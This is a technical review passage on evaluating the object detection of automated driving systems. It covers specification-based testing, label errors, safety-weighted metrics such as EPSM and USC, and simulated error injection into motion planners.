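Developers can check whether an error would change what the car should do, instead of collecting more images. *Specification-Based Testing of the Image-Recognition Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language for rules about how the car should respond, the Bounding Box Specification Language (BBSL). Formal languages are a poor fit for raw images because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, pixel values are not symbols such as "vehicle" or "ahead". BBSL avoids this difficulty by describing the positions of bounding boxes around objects.

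One simple rule requires the car to stop if another vehicle's box reaches into a zone at the bottom of the image, where near objects appear. The test applies this rule to the reference box, which gives the correct response, and then to the detector's box. The detector passes if the two responses match, even if the boxes overlap poorly. It fails if it reports no vehicle.

In an earlier paper, Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL*, applied this rule to 2,736 vehicles in KITTI images. They compared the results with the usual overlap test, which here required an IoU of at least 0.6:

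| Result | Vehicles that require a stop | Vehicles that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | 404 | 1,744 |
| Passes only the driving rule | 34 | 345 |
| Passes only the IoU test | 28 | 4 |
| Fails both tests | 103 | 74 |

The detector passed the driving rule for 92.4% of the vehicles and the IoU test for 79.7%. The 92.4% is misleading because the failure rate was much higher among vehicles that required a stop (131 of 569, or 23%) than among the rest (3.6%). The IoU test would have passed 28 of the 131, in which a small displacement moved the box out of the stopping zone. Some of these 28 failures may be harmless in practice, since a box can cross the rule's sharp boundary by one pixel.

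Tanaka's thesis adds a newer detector, YOLOv8, to the comparison. When both detectors are trained on KITTI, YOLOv8 beats the older YOLOv3 on IoU at a strict threshold of 0.8 (61.0% against 52.3%), but does worse at the looser threshold of 0.6 (74.6% against 79.7%) and on the driving rule (88.8% against 92.4%). YOLOv8 may draw more precise boxes but find fewer vehicles, which is a simpler explanation than Tanaka's interpretation that better accuracy can accompany lower safety. When both detectors are trained on COCO instead, YOLOv8 does much better on the driving rule (84.5% against 70.5%), so its lower score on KITTI does not hold in general.

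Formal rules can also reveal gaps in a test set. For a rule with a stopping zone and a zone straight ahead, four carefully chosen vehicles covered every combination of conditions. A more complex rule had eight possible responses and 28 combinations of conditions. A set of 8,380 vehicles covered seven of the responses but only 14 of the combinations, so developers would know which situations to look for next.

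The method can only find errors that its rules describe. The rules in these experiments apply to one vehicle at a time, use height in the image as a measure of distance, and rely on fixed zones. On a hill, or at a different speed, the same box would require a different response. Developers therefore still need varied images to discover errors that no rule describes.

### Label errors and leakage

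When a detector makes few errors, mistakes in the ground truth can outnumber them. Suppose a detector misses 10 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set. If annotators also labelled 20 people on advertising posters as pedestrians and the detector correctly ignored them, the measured number of misses is 30. Annotators can also overlook a real person, in which case a correct detection counts as a false positive.

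Checking every disagreement between the detector and the labels by hand will find mistakes by either the detector or the annotator, but not a pedestrian in dark clothing whom both overlooked. This is the most dangerous case, because the test records no error. To find such people, developers can have a second annotator label a sample of images without seeing the first set of boxes, or compare the labels with lidar data.

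Leakage occurs when test images, or close copies of them, are also in the training data. If developers split video frames between the training and test sets at random, one frame of a pedestrian may go into the training set and the next, taken a fraction of a second later, into the test set. The detector can then score well by recognising a scene it has seen before. Developers should put all the images from a drive, and preferably from a street, in the same set, since a detector can also learn the background of a familiar junction.

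Public datasets make leakage hard to rule out. Tanaka and colleagues took publicly available YOLOv3 parameters trained on KITTI and tested them on KITTI images. Their two test sets do not overlap each other, but they do not report whether either overlaps the training images. The KITTI-trained detector passed the IoU test for 79.7% of vehicles, compared with 44.6% for the same design trained on COCO. Leakage could explain the gap, but so could training on images of German roads taken with KITTI's camera.

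Copies within a test set do less harm, but they can make it look larger than it is. An experiment in Tanaka's thesis drew 20,000 cases at random, with repeats, from the same 2,736 vehicles. The test still covered 6.15% of image positions.

### How far synthetic images can replace real ones

Developers cannot safely stage a child running in front of a car in fog, so they need synthetic images for some conditions. They can alter a real photograph, as Pettersen and Zhu did, or generate the whole scene in a simulator. *STADA* (2026) describes a way to generate such scenes from formal driving rules, which specify how road users are arranged and how that arrangement changes over time. These scenes could fill the gaps that a coverage check finds, if the detector responds to them as it would to real ones.

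SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme, models the physics of cameras, radar and lidar and checks the simulated sensor outputs against tests with real vehicles. It has also worked with a consortium led by Kanazawa University to share scenarios in which cameras and lidar failed to recognise objects during road trials. These scenarios are especially useful because a simulator should reproduce known failures.

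A similar miss rate on real and synthetic images is not enough to validate a simulator. Suppose developers recreate 200 real encounters in fog, and the detector misses 20 people in each version. If it misses only four of the same people in both, most of the simulated misses have a different cause from the real ones, and fixing them may not help on the road. Developers can still use that simulator's images to look for weaknesses, but they should confirm each weakness with real images and use only real encounters to estimate the miss rate.

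## Scoring a detector by the danger of its errors

A test set with plenty of dangerous cases can still rank the wrong detector first if every miss has the same weight in the score. In an invented test with 100 pedestrians, 10 are about to cross in front of the car. Detector A misses 8 people, including 4 of those 10. Detector B misses 15, all on distant pavements. If neither detector ever reports a pedestrian who isn't there, average precision equals recall, so A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.85, even though only A misses people the car could hit.

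### An early safety score

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) reports such reversals with real detectors. Its score starts from the number of errors and the overlap of the boxes. For each missed object, software predicts the next few seconds and checks whether the object comes closer to the car than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving distances, allows. If it does, the likely impact speed and the type of road user determine a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. The worst miss in each image sets the factor for the whole image. Slow detection lowers the score further.

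In one KITTI scene, with the speeds raised so that a collision would follow, the detector found five of nine objects and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car would probably have killed, so its safety score was 0.

| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Simulated motorway: mAP | Simulated motorway: safety score |
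|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the motorway, RRC found only 4% of the objects but had the highest safety score, which Volk and colleagues attribute to its finding the most objects relevant to a collision. This is little reason to choose RRC, since all three motorway scores fall in the lowest of five bands, "insufficient, high risk of fatality". On KITTI, Faster R-CNN loses its clear lead over YOLOv3 when scored for safety, but a difference of 0.02 without error margins doesn't establish which is safer. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, but these results can't establish which ranking is right because no car drove with these detectors.

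### EPSM: how critical is the object?

The successor to this score is EPSM, the environmental perception safety metric of Gamerdinger and colleagues. They dropped the factor for slow detection because it correlated strongly with the collision factor, and they replaced the four injury classes with continuous scales.

The first step rates each object's criticality from 0 to 1. For vehicles, EPSM converts the time to collision (TTC), in seconds, with this formula:

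$$C_{TTC} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(TTC-2.5)}}$$

The result is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. An object that will narrowly miss the car has no time to collision, so EPSM also calculates a rating for the moment when the two will be closest. It derives one value from the time until that moment and another from the distance between them then, and keeps the larger. This can overstate the danger. For example, a lorry that is one second from passing the car on the far side of a motorway, 15 metres away, gets 0.99. A third rating repeats the calculation for the vehicle behind, which might run into the car. EPSM uses the highest of the three ratings.

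Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so EPSM draws a circle around each one with a radius equal to the distance they cover in four seconds at their own speed. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the radius is 5.6 metres. The criticality is 1 if the car is inside the circle, and the paper gives no value for a car outside it. This is a serious gap, because the radius depends on the pedestrian's speed and not on the car's, and is zero for someone standing still in the road. A car at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so a pedestrian walking 20 metres ahead is already an emergency, even though the car is still outside the circle.

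A later paper from the same group, *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026), improves the rule. The new rule assumes a pedestrian speed of 2.8 m/s and treats anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance as critical. In simulated crash scenes, it identified 45% of the critical pedestrians, while time to collision identified only 3%.

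Both figures depend on the definition of "critical". The labels in this test cover any pedestrian who could reach the car's path by walking in any direction, whereas time to collision covers only people already on a collision course. The new rule is based on much the same reasoning as the labels, which favours it, yet it still misses more than half. Gamerdinger and colleagues acknowledge that no standard definition exists. They also trained a statistical model that found 94% of critical objects of all types, but they tuned its decision threshold on the test data. Even a perfect result would only show that the model reproduces the rules behind the labels.

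### EPSM: how bad would the collision be?

The second step rates severity. For pedestrians, EPSM uses a regression model fitted to real accidents. The probability of death or serious injury, $P_{KSI}$, depends on the car's speed $V$ and the pedestrian's age $A$:

$$P_{KSI} = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z}, \qquad z = -2.9893 + 0.0013\,V^2 + 0.0286\,A$$

The paper does not state the unit of $V$, but only km/h gives plausible results. For a pedestrian aged 40 and a car at 50 km/h, $z$ is 1.40 and the probability is 0.80. Entering the same speed as 13.9 m/s would give 0.17, and the probability would reach 0.5 only at 136 km/h.

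EPSM then converts the probability to a severity $I$. If death alone has a probability of at least 0.5, severity lies between 0.8 and 1. Otherwise, a $P_{KSI}$ of at least 0.5 gives a severity between 0.4 and 0.8, and a lower one gives a severity below 0.4. At 50 km/h the model puts the probability of death at only 0.05, so the second rule applies:

$$I = 0.4 + 0.4 \times \frac{0.80-0.5}{0.5} = 0.64$$

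The third step multiplies criticality by severity to give the weight of the error. If the detector misses this pedestrian, her criticality is 1 and nobody else is in the scene, the results are:

| | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of death or serious injury | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Severity | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Weight | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Safety score | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| EPSM's description | Very bad | Good, low risk of bodywork damage |

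The last entry is hard to defend, since the car has a one-in-three chance of killing or seriously injuring the pedestrian. It results from the conversion, which treats any probability below one half as a prediction of no harm to her. That may be reasonable for guessing the most likely outcome of one collision, but it is unsuitable for measuring risk. The descriptions are also somewhat arbitrary, since Volk and colleagues called a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" and EPSM calls the same range "bad".

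Missing a child also lowers the score less than missing a 40-year-old does. For an eight-year-old hit at 50 km/h, the formula gives a probability of 0.62 and a severity of 0.50. Research detectors already miss children more often than adults, and this weighting would make that gap look smaller. Developers can avoid this by using one fixed age for every pedestrian.

### EPSM: giving the worst errors more weight

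One fatal miss should not disappear among many correct detections. EPSM therefore multiplies the first weight in a sorted list by 16 and the second by 4. With weights $w$ and criticalities $c$, the object score is:

$$S_{obj} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + \sum_{i\ge2} w_i}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + \sum_{i\ge2} c_i}$$

This works only if correctly detected objects have a weight of 0 and the weights are sorted from largest to smallest. The paper instead says to sort them "in increasing order", which contradicts its stated aim of emphasising the worst case. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian at 50 km/h but finds three vehicles, each with a criticality of 0.5. Sorting the weights in decreasing order gives a score of 0.46, while increasing order gives 0.94, which EPSM describes as "very good". Anyone who programs the formula from the text should check the sort order first.

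EPSM also scores lane detection, using how far ahead the detected lane reaches, how far it deviates sideways and how fast a collision with oncoming traffic would be. It combines the two scores in a way that favours the worse one:

$$S_p = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_{obj})^5 + (1-S_{lane})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

An object score of 0.46 and a lane score of 0.9 give a combined score of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary average. A final adjustment reflects how object and lane errors interact. If the detector misses a car in the next lane but locates the vehicle's own lane accurately, the vehicle should stay clear of the missed car, so a small bonus raises the score from 0.53 to 0.58. If the detected lane wrongly extends over a missed road user, the score falls, and it falls most when the time to collision is under two seconds.

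### EPSM on simulated crashes

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from 159 scenarios in DeepAccident, a synthetic dataset of crashes modelled on US accident reports. Detection looked excellent by the usual measures, with a mean F1-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974. The EPSM scores were lower, averaging 0.697 for objects, 0.542 for lanes and 0.552 combined. The lowest combined score was 0.012. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the two vehicles drew closer, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

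That scenario is a good example of what the score measures. The averages are less informative because F1 and EPSM use different scales, so 0.697 and 0.974 cannot be compared directly. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of a lidar and a lane detector instead of trained networks, so the experiment does not rank any real detectors. It also cannot connect low scores with crashes, because the dataset's designers scripted every scenario to end in a crash, whatever the simulated detector reported.

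### How much braking or steering an error demands

A second approach leaves injuries out and calculates how hard the car would have to brake or steer. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use separate measures for misses and phantoms. For an object moving at constant speed, the required braking is:

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t_{react})}$$

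Here $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ is the distance and $t_{react}$ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a missed, stationary van at 50 km/h would have to brake at 3.7 m/s² from 30 metres and at 6.1 m/s² from 20 metres. From 10 metres the formula gives 16.5 m/s², which is more than a car can achieve, so the method caps the value at 10. The highest value during a miss is the maximum deceleration rate (MDR). For misses, the full calculation also includes the object's own acceleration. The paper rates values below 2 m/s² as safe, values from 4 to 6 as critical and values above 6 as imminent danger.

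For phantoms, the false speed reduction (FSR) is the average required braking multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. One phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the FSR was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. Kaul and colleagues classify an FSR of 2.5 m/s or more as critical.

The third measure, lateral evasion acceleration (LEA), is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. For one missed car in the same lane, MDR reached its cap while LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough to avoid the car. The calculation does not account for whether the next lane was free.

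Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to two datasets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and report that 65 to 93% of errors fall below their criticality thresholds. This supports the case against counting all errors equally, but the share depends heavily on how the software identifies objects the car could hit. The standard check tests only whether two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, and ignores lanes and barriers. On nuScenes it produced 2,946 critical misses across three detection systems. About 90% of those involving cars were off the recorded car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter check, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, left 47. It can overlook collisions that would follow from a later change of course, so the realistic number probably lies between the two.

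Recorded drives distort the measures in another way, because the car does not react to the detector's errors. A driver who saw the van that the detector missed would have slowed down, which lowers MDR, whereas a car relying on the detector would have kept going. Phantoms have the opposite effect, because the recorded car does not brake for them and the required braking keeps adding up. The largest FSR in the results is 200 m/s (720 km/h), far more speed than a road car could lose. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but explicitly not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

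### Boxes that are too small or too far away

EPSM and the effort measures first sort detections into hits and misses. A third measure, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), rates the position of the boxes that count as hits. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) sets out its two requirements. Seen from the car, the detected box must cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object. A planner that relies on such a box should react at least as early as it would with the object's true position.

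To measure coverage, USC divides the shared area by the area of the reference box, not by the combined area as IoU does. The shifted box in the earlier IoU example scored 0.60, but it covers only 75% of the pedestrian's 40-by-100-pixel reference box. A box 60 pixels wide and 110 high that encloses her has almost the same IoU, 0.61, but covers 100%. The second box is safer because it leaves no part of her in the space the planner treats as free.

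The distance part compares the nearest point and the visible corners of the two boxes. If the object is 20 metres away and the detector puts it at 22, the ratio is 20/22, or 0.91. A box at the correct distance or closer gets 1. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) prints this formula with "max" where its explanation requires "min". As printed, the formula would not penalise boxes for being too far away and would reward them for being too close. The 2022 version has "min". Multiplying coverage by the distance ratio gives the USC score, which for the shifted box at 22 metres is 0.75 × 0.91, or 0.68.

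A detector could get a perfect USC score by placing every box directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. Missed objects don't affect the score either, because it can only be calculated for detected boxes. In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues therefore average USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, to produce NDS-USC. In a comparison of detectors on nuScenes, the camera-based PGD and the camera-and-lidar system BEVFusion did well on the usual measures but had weaker USC scores.

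USC ignores the object's class, on the reasoning that a car should avoid hitting anything. That holds for the planner's immediate task, but in the Tempe crash the system discarded the woman's movement history when it changed her class, a problem that even a perfect USC score would not have revealed.

### Do the scores predict collisions?

Liao and colleagues also compared detector scores with collision rates when simulated cars drove with those detectors. A correlation of 1 would mean that collisions fall in a straight line as the score rises:

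| Measure | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

This is good evidence for NDS-USC, although it comes from the people who designed the metric. The 2026 paper also does not give the number of detectors behind the figures. USC alone barely outperformed NDS. The gain came from combining them, which makes sense because USC covers badly placed boxes and NDS also covers missed objects and phantom detections.

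Average precision looked much better in an earlier test by another group. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving software and had each drive 36 routes in the simulator CARLA. Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions, and NDS had 0.907. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation for average precision to 0.955.

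With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.903 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.97, so small differences between these measures mean little. The 16 were eight designs, each taken halfway through training and at the end. They probably varied a lot in overall quality, and a detector that is worse at everything is also worse at finding the car in front. Average precision may therefore separate good detectors from poor ones without helping developers choose between two good ones, which is the choice they usually face.

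Schreier and colleagues also tested a measure of how far the planned path changes when the planner receives detections instead of the true objects. Its correlation with collisions was only 0.770. One likely reason is that a needless stop and a failure to stop can change the path by the same distance.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

Average precision covers all confidence thresholds, but a car drives with a particular setting. In the pedestrian example used earlier to explain precision and recall, the detector made these errors:

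| Threshold | Missed pedestrians | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1 |

If a miss is $r$ times as harmful as a false report, the total harm at the lowest, middle and highest thresholds is proportional to $6r+22$, $10r+5$ and $20r+1$. The lowest threshold is best when $r$ is above 4.25, and the highest only when $r$ is below 0.4. Most people would consider missing a pedestrian far more than 4.25 times as harmful as braking needlessly, which favors a low threshold. But a car that braked hard for 22 false reports for every 50 pedestrians would be undriveable, and some of those stops would cause rear-end crashes.

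Software can ease the trade-off between missed objects and false detections by waiting for confirmation. Schreier and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second, this adds a delay of about 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. The rule removes brief false detections but also delays objects that the detector finds only intermittently. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of frames, independently each time, the chance of four detections in a row is 41%.

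The threshold can also decide which detector looks safer. Kaul and colleagues used 0.1 for all three of their systems and got these results for cars on nuScenes:

| System | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

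BEVFusion produced fewer than a tenth as many phantoms as either of the others, but missed the most cars. A confidence of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in each system, so part of this difference may disappear if developers adjust the thresholds until all three miss the same number of cars. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest plotting the effort measures against recall. EPSM's object score has a worse problem. Its formula adds up only real objects, so phantoms do not lower the score, and a developer could raise it by lowering the threshold.

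### What each measure has to assume

| Measure | Motion | Injury | Planner | Tested against collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volk and colleagues | Predicted positions and RSS distances | Four classes by impact speed | Needs to know about every critical object | No |
| EPSM | Present motion continues; pedestrians may turn | Regression models from real crashes | Hits a critical object that the detector misses | No |
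| MDR, FSR and LEA | Constant speed or acceleration | None | Brakes or steers after 0.3 seconds | No |
| NDS-USC | None beyond the speed error in NDS | None | Treats space outside the boxes as free | Yes, in simulation |
| Distance-weighted average precision | None | None | None | Yes, in simulation |

The two measures with collision tests also assume the least about motion and injury. They currently have the best support for choosing between detectors. EPSM and the effort measures are more useful for picking out individual errors to investigate, because they express danger in terms an engineer can check, such as seconds to impact or metres per second squared.

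Collision counts would not be enough to validate EPSM. Both simulation studies counted every collision once, however severe it was, so their counts can't show whether a measure is right to give more weight to a fast impact with a pedestrian. Researchers would have to record the speed and the victim in every simulated collision, estimate the injuries and check whether injuries fall as the EPSM score rises. If they estimated injuries with the same regression model that EPSM uses, an error in the model would affect both the score and the injury estimates, and could go unnoticed.

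## Testing how recognition errors change what the vehicle does

A car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its path 30 metres ahead. If the software reacts after 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 18 metres. If the recognition system first misclassifies her for one second as something the planner does not brake for, the car travels another 14 metres in that second and hits her at about 18 km/h.

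The impact speed depends on the initial speed $v$, the braking $a$, the distance $D$, the reaction time $t_r$ and the duration of the error $t_e$:

$$v_{hit} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,\big(D - v\,(t_r + t_e)\big)}$$

| Duration of the error | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops 5 m before the pedestrian |
| 0.8 s | Stops 1 m before her |
| 1.0 s | Hits her at 18 km/h |
| 1.5 s | Hits her at 40 km/h |
| 2.0 s | Hits her at 50 km/h, before braking begins |

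If she were 60 metres away, even the two-second error would be harmless.

A score on recorded images may not show this difference. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 400 images, recorded at 20 images a second, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of them. Recall is 95% whether those 20 images are scattered or consecutive. Tracking software can fill in scattered misses, but 20 consecutive misses leave the pedestrian undetected for a full second. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, warn that bad weather and partly hidden objects delay detection as well as causing errors.

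A recorded drive also stays the same whatever errors the software makes. In a closed-loop test, the car's steering and braking determine what it perceives next, so an error can grow, or the car can recover from it.

### Inserting errors between recognition and planning

Developers could run a real detector in a simulator and wait for a dangerous error, but that might take a very large number of runs. Error injection produces the error on demand. The simulator knows the true position of every road user, so a small program can take the correct object list, alter it and pass it to the planner. Nascimento and colleagues used these alterations:

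| Error | Change to the object list | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Removes a real car | First, second or third crossing car |
| Phantom | Adds a car that does not exist | Three versions |
| Shifted positions | Moves all detected vehicles | One version |
| Rotated positions | Turns all positions around the test car, as a crooked camera would | 5°, 10°, 20° or 25° to the left or right |
| Blind region | Hides a strip of the field of view | Centred 40°, 50° or 60° to the left |
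| Delay | Freezes the list, then replays the stored data late | 20 or 40 simulation cycles |

These make 20 settings. The researchers combined each with five probabilities of occurrence, from 1% to 50%, and made the errors either intermittent or permanent. They ran each of the 200 combinations about 50 times and added about 9,000 runs without errors. After they discarded runs in which the simulator failed, 18,356 remained.

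In every run, the test car started 250 metres from the same junction, where it had to cross a one-way street. Five cars with right of way approached on that street at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicted when the junction would be free, chose the nearest gap the car could reach within the speed limit, and adjusted the car's speed so that it arrived in the middle of that gap.

The paper reports how much each error multiplied the odds of a crash. It rounds the odds without errors to 0.01, but the standard error implies a crash rate of about 1.3%, from which the other rates follow approximately:

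| Injected error | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Approximate crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| Miss | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 6% |
| Blind region | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 6% |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 3% |
| Phantom | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 3% |
| Delay | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 2% |
| Shifted positions | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 2% |

These averages combine errors of the same type that had very different effects. Turning all positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a crash by 7.2, while turning them 25° to the left made no significant difference. The crossing cars all came from the left, so the direction of the error probably determined whether they seemed to be out of the way. A delay of 40 cycles tripled the odds, but one of 20 cycles had no clear effect. Errors involving the third crossing car cut the odds to about a quarter, although the paper's text describes this as an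 increase.

The odds also depended on how often errors occurred. Errors with a probability of 5% left the odds unchanged, and those with a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.5. At 1% the odds appeared to fall, and Nascimento and colleagues suggest that slight noise may make the planner more cautious. But the interval for that result (0.36 to 1.05) includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the apparent fall could be due to chance and doesn't need that explanation.

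These results may not apply to better control software. Even with correct information, the software tested crashed in 1.3% of crossings, or about one in 80, which no company could accept on a public road. A better controller might cope easily with some of these errors and badly with others. The experiment also makes phantoms look less dangerous than they are, because all the other cars were on the cross street and none could run into the back of a test car that braked for nothing. Nascimento and colleagues expect the ranking to change with the road layout and the control system. Developers should therefore use the same method to measure the odds again with their own planner.

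The second outcome measure, the test car's minimum distance from the nearest crossing car, is harder to interpret. Without errors, it averaged 8.6 metres. Injecting errors reduced it by 1.62 metres when the probability of error was 1% and by 1.52 metres when it was 25%. If the errors themselves were responsible, 25 times as many should have had a larger effect. Some other difference between the runs with and without injection may explain part of the reduction.

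### Faults in the sensor data

Altering the object list tests the planner but bypasses the recognition system. FADE, a testing method from 2025, instead injects faults into the camera and lidar data and searches for those that make Baidu's Apollo driving software behave dangerously. The recognition software processes the faulty data, so the test also shows whether one sensor can compensate for another. According to Nascimento and colleagues, this work found that physical damage to cameras or lidars significantly increases the risk of an accident. A search is good at finding dangerous faults, but because it seeks them out, the share of its runs ending in a crash doesn't estimate how often cars would crash on the road.

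Raising a fault in steps shows how much the car can tolerate. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, limited how far a lidar could see, in a scenario with an obstacle and speeds up to 80 km/h:

| Visibility | Share of runs with a collision | Assumed frequency of visibility this poor or worse |
|---|---|---|
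| 80 m | 0% | 100% |
| 60 m | 0% | 37% |
| 45 m | 0% | 14% |
| 30 m | 66% | 5% |
| 20 m | 100% | 1.8% |
| 15 m | 100% | 0.7% |

With the paper's values, the RSS formula for safe distances requires about 81 metres of visibility, but in the closed-loop test the car avoided every collision with 45 metres. RSS is meant to be cautious, as it assumes that the car accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes at only 4.5 m/s². The test showed that the actual limit was between 30 and 45 metres.

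The researchers then multiplied the collision rate by the severity and the frequency of the condition. The risk was highest at 20 metres of visibility, because visibility of 15 metres was rarer and the collisions were no worse. But the researchers assumed that the frequencies were successive powers of 1/e instead of taking them from weather records. A developer would need local measurements of these frequencies before using the calculation to decide which fault to correct first.

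A second test added random points to the lidar data. At densities from 0.75% to about 3%, every run produced hazardous behaviour but no collision, so recording only collisions would have made even the 3% level look safe. At 6%, every run ended in a collision.

### High perception scores and failed plans

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that make a planner fail even when the detector scores very well. They call these errors adversarial because a search program constructs them for this purpose, but such errors can occur without anyone tampering with the car.

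The search starts with a simulated drive that is safe when the planner has correct information. The program hides one vehicle at a time for the whole drive and records which omissions cause a collision. It then shortens each omission by repeated halving until it finds roughly the briefest one that still causes a crash. Finally, it restores more of the missing detections at random and adds small errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

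Sadeghi and colleagues did this for two planners in five scenarios. The perception score was NDS, either alone or combined with a penalty for long uninterrupted misses. These are the results when the search maximised NDS alone:

| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |
| Right turn | 27 | 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
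| Overtaking | 22 | 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Following a car in lane | 148 | 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and an average position error of 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision. Most of the crash-causing sequences scored higher than 99% of the BEVFusion detector's results on real scenes. Measures that penalise boxes for leaving part of an object uncovered, such as USC, might not help much either, because the errors are so small on average. The errors were dangerous because they occurred close to the moment when the two vehicles met.

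The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The sequences were fairly typical under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, but none of the 100 random error samples that the researchers drew from that model in each scenario caused a collision. They had tuned the system until this was true. By the rule used earlier for tests without failures, 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%. Small random changes to a dangerous sequence usually made the drive safe again, which suggests that such sequences are rare. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently calculate their total probability.

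The simulation also simplified the other road users, which were all cars and followed fixed paths whatever the test car did. In real traffic, the oncoming driver in the left turn might have braked. The counterexamples are most useful for finding weaknesses in a planner. For example, some sequences misled the tracker by moving a car's reported position a little at a time, a weakness an engineer can correct.

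### Driving systems without an object list

Error injection needs an object list to alter, but some newer systems do not depend on one. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a move from separate modules to end-to-end systems, in which one trained model turns sensor data into a planned path, and to vision-language-action models, which also process language. If a car using one of these systems drives towards a pedestrian, there may be no object list to show whether the system missed her or detected her and planned badly.

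The cheapest test compares the planned path with the path that a human driver took in a recording. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the planned positions $p_t$ and the recorded positions $p_t^*$ over $T$ moments:

$$ADE = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - p_t^*\rVert$$

The final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last moment. Neither error measures safety. A path half a metre to the left of the driver's has the same error as one half a metre to the right, even if there is a cyclist on the right and nothing on the left. Waiting behind a stopped van can be as safe as passing it, but gets a poor score if the recorded driver passed.

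A model can also score well without recognising much. In ordinary driving, the next few seconds usually resemble the last few, so keeping the current speed and steering angle is often close to what the human driver did. Tang, Feng and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that existing designs let models use the car's own motion as a shortcut. The shortcut fails when a pedestrian steps out, but this is rare in recordings, so these failures have little effect on the average score.

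Errors also accumulate differently on the road than in a recording. At 50 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the car half a metre sideways in two seconds. A recording doesn't show this drift, because every image was taken from the human driver's path. In a closed loop, the model has to continue from the wrong position, where its view may be unlike anything in its training data.

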